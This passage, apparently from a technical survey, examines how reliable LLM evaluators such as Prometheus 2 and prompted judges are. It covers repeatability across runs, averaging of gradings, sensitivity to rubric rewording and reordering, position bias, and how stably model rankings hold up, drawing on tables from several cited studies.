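Kim and colleagues also tested whether the two grading formats lead to similar results, using pairs in which people had chosen a winner. Each judge compared the two responses directly and also scored each one separately to see which got the higher score. HHH Alignment is a set of 221 pairs that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

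| Accuracy, separate scores / direct comparison | HHH Alignment | MT Bench pairs | Auto-J's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B | 46.6% / 75.6% | 48.1% / 69.1% | 47.4% / 76.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.2% / 74.7% | 63.2% / 70.8% | 68.1% / 75.1% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 81.5% / 85.5% | 61.7% / 72.0% | 66.5% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 83.7% / 91.0% | 68.0% / 79.9% | 54.3% / 83.1% |

Prometheus 2 7B has the smallest accuracy gap between formats, and Kim and colleagues take small gaps as a sign of robustness. But two formats can be equally accurate and still produce different verdicts on the same pairs. On HHH Alignment, the 7B model was wrong on about a quarter of pairs in each format. If it never got the same pair wrong in both formats, its verdicts would differ on 51% of all pairs.

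Ties probably also explain part of the gap. Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often tie, and a tie does not rank the right response first. GPT-4's fall from 83% to 54% on Auto-J's pairs is hard to explain unless many ties counted as errors. If they did, a noisier grader may have an advantage, because random variation will break some ties in favor of the right response.

### Averaging several gradings

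The simplest remedy for noise is to grade a response several times and average the scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the benefit. Suppose each score is the evaluator's own long-run average for that response plus a random error. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance of those long-run averages across responses and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the error. The reliability of one grading is $\rho_1 = \sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. Averaging $k$ gradings with independent errors divides the error variance by $k$, which gives

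$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

For Prometheus 2 7B on FLASK, $\rho_1$ is about 0.60. Averaging three gradings raises this to $1.8/2.2 = 0.82$, five to $3.0/3.4 = 0.88$, and six to 0.90. An average of three gradings by the 7B model should therefore be about as repeatable as a single grading by GPT-4. The alpha from three runs can be used as $\rho_1$ because it describes a single run, not the average of the three.

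*k-Rater Reliability* (2022) uses the formula for averaged human ratings and notes that it strictly applies to the intraclass correlation, which alpha approximates when it treats scores as evenly spaced numbers. Psychologists also use the formula to predict how lengthening an exam affects its reliability. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) discusses whether the exam questions must be equivalent. Repeated gradings are closer to equivalent than exam questions are, because each is a draw from the same model with the same prompt. At temperature 0, the assumption of independent errors fails because repeated gradings give the same verdict and add no information.

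Averaging does not remove bias, such as an extra half point for every long letter. This bias is part of $\sigma_t^2$ in the formula because it makes scores differ between responses in a repeatable way. A stronger preference for length can therefore increase reliability while making the scores less valid.

If the random errors are unrelated to human scores, averaging raises the correlation with people from $r_1$ to

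$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_1}$$

This matters for the 7B model's correlation of 0.545 with human scores on FLASK. Kim and colleagues state that they averaged their direct-assessment results over three runs, which could mean averaging the scores or averaging three correlations. If they averaged the scores, a user who grades each response once should expect a correlation of only about 0.47. If they averaged the correlations, averaging each response's scores over unlimited runs could raise the correlation to 0.70. It seems more likely that they averaged the scores, because 0.70 is about the ceiling estimated earlier for a grader with perfect judgment, given the noise in the human scores.

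Averaging repeated scores is less useful when a grader already gives similar scores each time. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), repeated calls to prompted judges agreed with a kappa of 0.886 to 0.969 even at a temperature of 1, and combining them brought little benefit. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar consistency in 12 prompted judges that scored essays. Nine reached a reliability of 0.80 with one grading and the other three with two, but each judge had its own systematic error, so repeated grading makes the scores more precise without removing the bias.

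Random errors also average out over many responses. For the German benchmark *MÖVE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

### Repeated runs of prompted judges

Poor repeatability also affects models that have not been fine-tuned as evaluators. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as prompted judges three times each at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie.

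| Prompted judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

(Accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries.)

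Even the best of these judges gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The alphas in that column are not directly comparable with Prometheus 2's on the same benchmark, because Prometheus 2 scored single responses from 1 to 5 and ran at a higher temperature. Repeatability also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges scored coherence fairly consistently but fluency very inconsistently.

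Adding worked examples to the SummaC prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed alpha by less than 0.02, but taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but their figures only weakly support this. Without sampling, accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is no more than the normal variation between runs. The main drawback of turning off sampling is that repeated runs give the same score, so voting across them has no effect.

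Schroeder and Wood-Doughty measured repeatability with many more runs. They chose 55 questions from three benchmarks, collected five answers to each, and asked three prompted judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick the best answer. Each judge repeated every choice 100 times at each of five temperatures. They summarised the results with McDonald's omega, which for $n$ runs with independent errors is

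$$\omega = \frac{\Lambda^2}{\Lambda^2 + \Theta}$$

where $\Lambda$ adds up how strongly each run follows the judgment that all the runs share, and $\Theta$ adds up the runs' error variances.

Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1. At temperature 0, it was exactly 1 for every judge and benchmark because all 100 verdicts were identical. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness".

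The omega values at temperatures above 0 are hard to interpret. Lower temperatures should make verdicts more repeatable, but Llama 3's omega on one benchmark was lower at temperature 0.25 (0.66) than at temperature 1 (0.71). Also, if all runs are equally good, omega has the same formula as Spearman-Brown and describes the reliability of all 100 verdicts combined. An omega of 0.70 would then imply a reliability of only 0.02 for one verdict. One possible cause of these results is that omega is designed for numerical scores, whereas these verdicts were letters from A to E in a random order. The values are therefore not comparable with Prometheus 2's alphas.

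The same judges reached an omega of about 0.99 on a simpler task, where they had the correct answer and only had to mark a response correct or incorrect. A clear task with an answer key probably makes a judge's scores more repeatable, though this experiment changed several things at once.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Two studies from 2026 measured repeatability and accuracy on the same material. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges from nine providers, all at temperature 0, and collected about 541,000 judgments. The researchers repeated each comparison three to five times for 17 of the judges, with caching turned off so that each repeat produced a new verdict. The table shows six of those judges on JudgeBench, where each pair of responses contains one that is objectively correct.

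| Prompted judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Verdicts that change with the order | Agreement with correct labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| GLM-5 | 0.840 | 22.7% | 0.596 |

The first three judges are almost equally repeatable, but Qwen 3 8B agrees far less with the correct labels than the other two. MiniMax M2.7 is less repeatable than Qwen but much more accurate. Across all 17 judges, the correlation between repeatability (alpha) and agreement with the correct labels (kappa) is about 0.32 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.69), so repeatability was at best a weak guide to accuracy.

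Much of Qwen's problem is that it prefers one position. On MT-Bench, where its alpha was 0.992, the share of wins for the first response was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Swapping the order of the responses can reveal this bias, but repeating the comparison in the same order preserves it. Prometheus 2's verdicts on JudgeBench also depended on the order.

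Tiwari found a similar split in direct assessment, where two prompted judges scored 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. Llama's scores were more repeatable but less accurate. They differed from the average human score by a mean of 27.7 points, compared with 18.6 for Qwen's, and correlated with it less strongly.

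Llama's correlation with human scores was 0.59 for factual questions but only 0.03 for mathematics, where Qwen reached 0.51. All the answers came from one weak model, so the exact figures may not hold for better answers. Since Llama's scores hardly varied between runs, averaging more runs would leave its overall correlation with human scores at about 0.28.

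## How much scores change when the rubric or the response is reworded

Grading a response again with the same prompt doesn't show how much the score varies with the wording of the rubric. Two users who want the same thing from a letter about a boiler might word their rubrics differently, one asking whether it is "firm without being rude" and the other whether it is "assertive but polite". If the letter gets a 3 with one rubric and a 4 with the other, the score depends partly on how the user phrased the request.

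Rewording the evaluator's instructions or the rubric shouldn't change the score, because the response and the standard are still the same. Rewording the response may change the score, depending on what the rubric measures. "Send someone by Friday" and "Please could you send someone by Friday" make the same request, so they should get the same score under a rubric about deadlines, but they may get different scores under a rubric about politeness.

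BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore never read instructions or a rubric, so rewording those has no effect on them. Rewording the response can change their scores a great deal. If the reference is "Please repair the boiler by Friday", an identical response has a ROUGE-L of 1. "Kindly fix the heating no later than Friday" shares only "the" and "Friday" with the reference and scores 0.29. (Rewording the question put to the chatbots is a separate matter, because they would then write different responses.)

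### Separating rewording from ordinary noise

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 letters, and 30 of the scores change when a user rewords the rubric. If 25 scores also change when it grades the letters again with the original rubric, rewording adds only about five changes.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, make this comparison with a benchmark of 880 items. They wrote five versions of the instructions for each of four grading tasks, and each item comes with two of them. One version asks whether a statement is "factually correct", for example, and another whether it is "accurate". The judge sees each item four times, twice with each wording. The score is the share of the $N$ items on which two verdicts, $s_i$ and $s_i'$, match:

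$$JSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta(s_i, s_i')$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Comparing the two wordings gives $JSS_{para}$, and comparing two runs of the same wording gives $JSS_{rep}$. The effect of rewording is the difference:

$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{para} - JSS_{rep}$$

For the 100 letters, this is $0.70 - 0.75 = -0.05$.

The correction works less well for noisy judges. For a single item, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two wordings. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and one run of each wording agrees with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. The expected difference is therefore

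$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The difference here is how often two runs with different rubric wordings give the same score, minus how often two runs with the same wording do. A decisive judge that always gives a letter a 3 with one wording and always a 4 with the other has a difference of 0 − 1 = −1. An undecided judge might give it a 3 in 60% of runs with one wording and in 40% with the other, and a 4 otherwise. Its difference is only 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04, although its most likely score also changed from 3 to 4.

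For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of items. Four of their results for scoring the coherence of summaries show the problem:

| Prompted judge | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.998 | 0.792 | −0.206 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |
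| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | −0.054 |

DeepSeek's difference is about the same as Gemini's, but its score stays the same much less often when the wording changes. Llama 3 8B, which also gave closely matching scores on repeated runs in Tiwari's test, never changed a score when the prompt stayed the same but changed a third of its scores when the prompt was reworded.

The software around a judge can also mask the effect of rewording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku through an agent program that graded items in batches of fifty, its agreement across wordings on coherence fell from 0.79 to 0.56. Its agreement with itself fell by more, to 0.68, so the measured effect of rewording shrank from −0.206 to −0.124.

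### Results for 25 prompted judges

The benchmark covers 25 prompted judges and no fine-tuned evaluators. All but one ran at a temperature of 0. For each task, the averages below leave out judges that were too noisy.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | −0.045 |
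| More relevant of two passages | A or B | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat effects smaller than 0.02 as unimportant. They also group the judges by company instead of counting each as independent evidence, because models from one company tend to share training data and methods. With this grouping, only the first two effects are clearly larger than 0.02.

The coherence task is the closest to how people use Prometheus, and rewording changed about 18 more scores in every 100 on this task than repeating the run did. Much of this effect comes from the five-point scale. Most of the changes were by a single point, and when the researchers merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect shrank to about 7 in every 100 (−0.074). The smaller effects on tasks with only two possible answers therefore don't prove that judgment is steadier there, because a judge can become much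 less sure of a "yes" without changing it to a "no".

Among three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the effect of rewording did not shrink steadily as the models got larger on any task. This differs from Kim and colleagues' finding that a larger base model gives more repeatable scores.

All these results assume that the two wordings mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant what "yes" meant in the other wording. A judge that answered both correctly was therefore counted as inconsistent. The 40 pairs of instructions in the current version passed automatic checks for this kind of fault, but no independent reviewer has confirmed that each pair asks for the same judgment.

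### Large changes in scores, small changes in agreement with people

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five prompted judges on 12 datasets at a temperature close to 0. They used five wordings of each grading task, an original and four paraphrases. They also ran each judge five times with a fixed prompt to measure ordinary noise.

With the fixed prompt, the runs agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa fell to 0.40 in the paper's table of results by task, but to 0.24 in its text. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the fall is large either way. Raising the temperature to 0.7 without any rewording lowered kappa to 0.39, so sampling at an ordinary temperature can change scores about as much as rewording does.

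Some of the paraphrases may not be fully equivalent. One changes the question of whether a response is "understandable" to whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. People who compared the wordings rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. But ten annotators who graded responses with the reworded instructions still agreed much better than the judges did, with a kappa of 0.80 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63.

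The choice of wording hardly affected how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores. On the three datasets with public human scores, the best wording's correlation was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. A judge's scores can change without affecting this correlation. For example, if a new wording makes a judge one point stricter on every response, every score changes but the correlation with human scores stays the same. The correlation can also stay about the same when the judge makes different errors under the two wordings, as long as the errors are about the same size overall.

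The second explanation seems to account for at least part of the result, because averaging over the wordings helped. On one dataset, scores from single wordings correlated with human scores at up to 0.44, and the average of all five correlated at 0.54. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a gain of that size if scores from two wordings correlate at only about 0.5. The gains on the other two datasets suggest correlations of about 0.7 and 0.8. These estimates are rough, since averaging also breaks ties. Averaging over wordings can help even at temperature 0, where repeating the same prompt adds almost nothing.

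Subasic and colleagues got a higher correlation, 0.63, on the same dataset by using only verdicts that more than half of the wordings produced. That figure isn't directly comparable, because their method leaves out responses with no majority verdict, which are probably the hardest to grade.

Rewording also changed which model ranked first in some tests. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with each wording. When answers to factual questions were graded for correctness, Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to last. On one set of everyday conversations, the ranking never changed. Yet individual scores had been steadier for correctness (a kappa of 0.47) than for open-ended quality (0.28). The correctness ranking probably changed more because the four models were close in factual accuracy, so small changes in scores were enough to reorder them.

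### Prompts that differ in more than wording

Other studies compare whole prompts, which may differ in layout or method as well as phrasing. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 12 prompted judges 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges used three prompts that assigned different roles and asked for verdicts in different formats. The researchers measured agreement with people by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of the human verdicts of that kind that the judge found.

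Averaged over languages and criteria, macro-F1 varied by less than one point across the prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest judges. It varied most for Qwen2.5-7B, which ranged from 21.7 to 30.1. Much of that variation came from the output format. In English, 99.4% of Qwen's verdicts were readable with one prompt and only 20.6% with another, and its macro-F1 fell from 31.6 to 9.3 because unreadable verdicts counted as errors. A user who always keeps Prometheus's own template should mostly avoid this problem.

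Although the strong judges' scores changed little on average, Gemini's macro-F1 in Hindi ranged from 60.1 to 66.4. The choice of prompt also mattered for comparing judges, since the same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. However, Mikhailov and colleagues collected one verdict per judge and prompt, so their results include random variation. Macro-F1 can also miss instability, because it can stay the same when a new prompt corrects some verdicts but makes an equal number of others wrong.

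*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of prompting four general models to grade text in 27 languages. One was a "Prometheus-style" prompt, which asks for an assessment of each criterion before an overall score. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a judge should have given similar scores in every language. The paper measured variation by dividing the standard deviation of the languages' average scores by their mean. The Prometheus-style prompt had the highest value, 0.165, and step-by-step reasoning had the lowest, 0.036. With a mean score of 4, these would be standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.14 points.

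That comparison somewhat favours step-by-step reasoning, because the researchers didn't use it for translation, where scores varied widely among languages with little training data. The results also don't cover the Prometheus models, since the four judges had no Prometheus training.

The same prompt change could affect judges' scores in opposite ways. Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. A prompt that works well for a general model may therefore work poorly for Prometheus.

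### Reordering and relabelling the rubric

A user can also rearrange a rubric without changing its descriptions, such as by listing them from 5 down to 1 or labelling the levels E to A instead of 1 to 5. The best response should still get the best grade. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested such changes on five prompted judges, using a template adapted from Prometheus's, temperature 0 and no reference answer. The table shows the share of scores that changed across 2,780 responses from BiGGen Bench.

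| Prompted judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of these changes must have been one point, because the average change was only slightly larger than the share of scores that changed. Results were broadly similar on other benchmarks, though using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3 32B's scores on MT Bench. Li and colleagues compared each new rubric with a single run of the original, so ordinary noise probably explains some of the changes. In Subasic and colleagues' study, repeated runs of the same prompt gave the same verdict only about 90% of the time, even at temperatures near 0.

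In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause by treating a rubric as a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may prefer an option because of its place in the list. They had judges grade each response with ten orders of a five-level rubric, chosen so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignores position should pick each one 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often than the last (27.8% against 16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

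Xu and colleagues also ran the usual order ten times as a control. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging over ten different orders raised the correlation with human scores by about 0.08 compared with averaging over ten runs of the usual order. For judges with little position bias, the gain was smaller or too uncertain to establish. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. When there was a gain, three orders achieved roughly two-thirds of it.

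Reordering the rubric also changed which response ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes may only have broken ties, which are common when a judge gives whole-number scores.

### What this means for Prometheus

All the effects above come from prompted judges. Li and colleagues used Prometheus's template but not the model. Subasic and colleagues used Prometheus only as unfamiliar data for a classifier that predicts when a verdict needs checking with other wordings. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* uses GPT-5.2 to reword the prompts for pairwise comparisons and discards wordings that produce too many contradictory verdicts. This is meant to improve the ranking and doesn't isolate how much rewording changes a judge's scores. The consistency tests by Kim and colleagues varied the run and the grading format, not the wording.

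Kim and colleagues included paraphrased rubrics in Prometheus's training data, which should make the model less sensitive to a rubric's phrasing. But the instructions around the rubric stayed the same, and the template always lists the scores from 1 to 5. Prometheus may therefore score reliably when a rubric is reworded, for example to say "assertive but polite", and less reliably when the instructions change or the rubric lists the scores from 5 to 1.

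Testing this would need some care, because Prometheus normally runs at a temperature of 1.0. Its repeated scores would probably match too rarely to meet the 90% requirement in *JudgeSense*. One alternative is to use squared differences, which also take the size of each change into account. Let $D_{rep}$ be the average squared difference between two gradings with the same wording, averaged over both wordings, and $D_{para}$ the same quantity for two gradings with different wordings. If the random errors are independent, then

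$$D_{para} - D_{rep} = \text{average of } (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the evaluator's long-run average scores for a response under the two wordings. For the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 on FLASK, $D_{rep}$ would be about 0.8 if the scores have a standard deviation of 1. If $D_{para}$ were 1.0, rewording would typically shift a response's average score by $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45 points. A user who grades each response once would hardly notice such a shift among the random errors, but it would remain after averaging many gradings with the same rubric.

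### Testing for stability and sensitivity together

An evaluator's scores can be stable without being accurate. An evaluator that ignores its rubric will pass every test that rewords the rubric, and so will BLEU, which doesn't use one. On the coherence task in *JudgeSense*, a grader that always answered 4 would be perfectly stable and would match the human score for 34.8% of summaries, compared with 45.2% for the most accurate of the 25 judges.

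In Huang and colleagues' tests, a rubric written for the specific task did not make Prometheus more accurate. So if rewording a rubric barely changes its scores, the model may be interpreting both versions correctly or making little use of either. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that the most stable prompting method was not the one that agreed best with human judgments.

A two-sided test distinguishes these cases. It combines changes that should leave the score alone with changes that should move it. For a good letter and a rubric about deadlines, the expected results are:

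| Change | Sound evaluator | Evaluator that ignores the rubric | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the rubric | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| List the rubric from 5 to 1 | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Redefine the scale so that 1 is best | 5 becomes 1 | Same score | Same score |
| Reword the letter but keep the deadline | Same score | Probably similar | Usually changes |
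| Delete the deadline from the letter | Lower score | Uncertain | May hardly change |

The second row lists the levels from 5 to 1 but keeps 5 as the best score, so an evaluator should give the same score as before. The third row makes 1 the best score, so an evaluator that still gives a good letter a 5 is relying on the usual meaning of the numbers instead of the descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines prompted judges for this kind of bias. Prometheus seems especially at risk because 5 was the best score throughout its training.

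Both parts of the test need a correction for noise. For changes that should not affect the score, this means subtracting the disagreement between repeated gradings. For changes that should lower the score, a user can subtract the number of scores that rose from the number that fell. If deleting the deadline lowers the scores of 60 out of 100 letters and raises those of 10, the net effect is 50 letters. Random errors alone would give a net effect near zero, as long as the user didn't select the letters by their original scores.

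The two results should stay separate because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. For example, the steadiest judges in Chen and colleagues' study would average a moderately good 0.63, even though they missed most of the changes that mattered.

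## Whether the scores rank language models stably

A developer choosing between two chatbots may not mind if rewording the rubric changes some individual scores, as long as the better chatbot still ranks higher. That depends on which of the evaluator's errors cancel out when the scores are averaged.

### From item scores to a ranking

The simplest ranking gives every model the same items, averages each model's scores and sorts the averages. Suppose the evaluator's score for model $i$ on item $j$ is

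$$x_{ij} = q_{ij} + c + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the quality of the response, $c$ is the evaluator's general leniency, $b_i$ is a lasting preference for or against the way model $i$ writes, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. The gap between models A and B is then

$$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = (\bar{q}_A - \bar{q}_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B)$$

An evaluator's leniency does not change how two models rank, because it raises both average scores equally. Random errors in the averages shrink as the number of items grows, but a preference for one model's style biases the comparison however many items are scored.

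The choice of items also adds variation, since one model may happen to be better at the questions in the test. Suppose two models' true mean scores differ by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across items. If the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the measured gap over $M$ items is $\sqrt{2/M}$, which is 0.16 with 80 items, the size of Vicuna Bench, and 0.045 with 1,000. With normally distributed errors, the better model would come first about 74% of the time with 80 items and 99% with 1,000.

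If each wording of the rubric also shifts the gap by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across wordings, the total error with 1,000 items is $\sqrt{0.045^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.067$, and the better model comes first only 93% of the time. Averaging repeated runs of the same wording reduces only the evaluator's random error, so the total stays near 0.067 if the standard deviation of 1 mostly reflects real differences between responses. Averaging over four wordings would halve the standard deviation of the shift and lower the total to 0.051. Such shifts can reorder models that are close together, as in Subasic and colleagues' test where rewording moved one model between first and last place.

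A paired comparison is more precise with the same items. Hard questions tend to lower both models' scores, so taking the difference on each item removes much of the variation between items. If the two models' scores correlate at $\rho$, the standard error of the mean difference becomes $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/M}$.

| Standard error of the gap | 80 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent | 0.16 | 0.045 |
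| Paired, with $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.11 | 0.032 |
| Independent, plus rewording | 0.17 | 0.067 |
| Paired, plus rewording | 0.12 | 0.059 |

Pairing helps a great deal with 80 items. With 1,000, rewording is already the larger source of error, and pairing does nothing about it.

Some rankings use wins instead of averages, which can change the order. If model A scores 5, 3 and 3 on three items and model B scores 1, 4 and 4, A has the higher average but B wins two of the three comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns wins into a ranking by giving each model a strength $\theta_i$, so that model $i$ beats model $k$ with probability $e^{\theta_i}/(e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_k})$. It can rank models even if some of them are never compared directly.

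### Rewording the questions put to the models

A ranking can also change because the graded models respond differently to a reworded question. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of this, covering 20 models and 39 tasks. Each score came from a script or an exact match with the correct answer, so no judge added instability.

For 25 of the tasks, the researchers had a language model generate paraphrases of the instructions and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left about 200 wordings per task. They measured how well the rankings from different wordings agreed with Kendall's $W$:

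$$W = \frac{S}{S_{max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i}(T_i - \bar{T})^2, \qquad S_{max} = \frac{m^2\,n(n^2-1)}{12}$$

Here $T_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all the wordings, and $\bar{T}$ is the average of these sums. $S_{max}$ is the value of $S$ when all $m$ wordings rank the $n$ models identically, so $W$ is 1 in that case. With this many wordings, $W$ is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of wordings.

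On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter, $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. One model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46%. Rewording can change the ranking when it hurts one model and helps another, but may not when it makes the task harder for all the models.

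Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of wordings whose rankings correlated negatively. But 175 wordings form more than 15,000 pairs, so the worst pair will be extreme. The values of $W$ are better evidence because they reflect all the wordings. The models in the main test were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

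*MÖVE* ran a similar test in 2026 on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which summarised 850 European Union legal documents. The three prompts differed in more than wording, ranging from a one-line instruction to a detailed request for four sections modelled on the reference summaries. The table shows how well the rankings from each pair of prompts agreed.

| Score used for the ranking | Kendall, lowest to highest | Average |
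|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.467 to 0.543 | 0.505 |
| SemScore, another embedding-based metric | 0.505 to 0.752 | 0.644 |
| Factual correctness, graded by GPT-4o-mini | 0.657 to 0.733 | 0.695 |
| Overall score, the average of all three | 0.581 to 0.771 | 0.683 |

A Kendall coefficient of 0.467 means that 28 of the 105 pairs of models changed order between the two prompts. Some models moved by up to ten places on BERTScore and seven on the overall score.

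The researchers conclude that combining metrics gives a more stable ranking than any single metric. Their table doesn't quite support this, because factual correctness alone was slightly more stable than the combination. Including BERTScore in the average probably made the combined ranking less stable.

BERTScore's rankings change easily, partly because the models' scores are so close together. The best and worst of the 15 models were only 0.121 apart, an average gap of less than 0.01 between neighbouring models. The most detailed prompt raised the average BERTScore by 0.028 compared with the simplest, and because the ranking also changed, some models must have gained more than others. Most of the large changes in rank were in the middle of the table, where a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 moves a model several places. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

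Adjacent models can also swap places in the ranking when the same judge grades them again. The average scores GPT-4o-mini gave varied little over ten runs, but their intervals are still about as wide as the gaps between adjacent models in the full benchmark of 39. When GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 graded the same responses, their scores varied two to four times as much as one judge's repeated scores. Some of this variation came from differences in leniency, which wouldn't affect a ranking, but the judges also ordered the responses differently.

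*MÖVE* recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers. In summarisation, 7 of 38 pairs of neighbouring models had 95% intervals that did not overlap. In question answering only 2 pairs did, and the top model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others. Requiring separate intervals is a strict test, since two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. A paired comparison on the same documents would probably distinguish more models, because the intervals describe each model separately.

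### Changing the judge's instructions

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept the responses fixed and varied only the judge. The test used 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed opponent. GPT-4.1, as a prompted judge at temperature 0, compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini in both orders, and the two verdicts together decided whether each prompt was a win, a loss or a tie. Scores range from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are level.

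| Change to the judge | Change in average score (points) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, same setup run again | about 1 | 21.2% |
| Task described as coding assistance | 0.47 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy given priority | 0.49 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | 4.09 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash replaces GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces GPT-4.1 | 3.97 | 35.0% |

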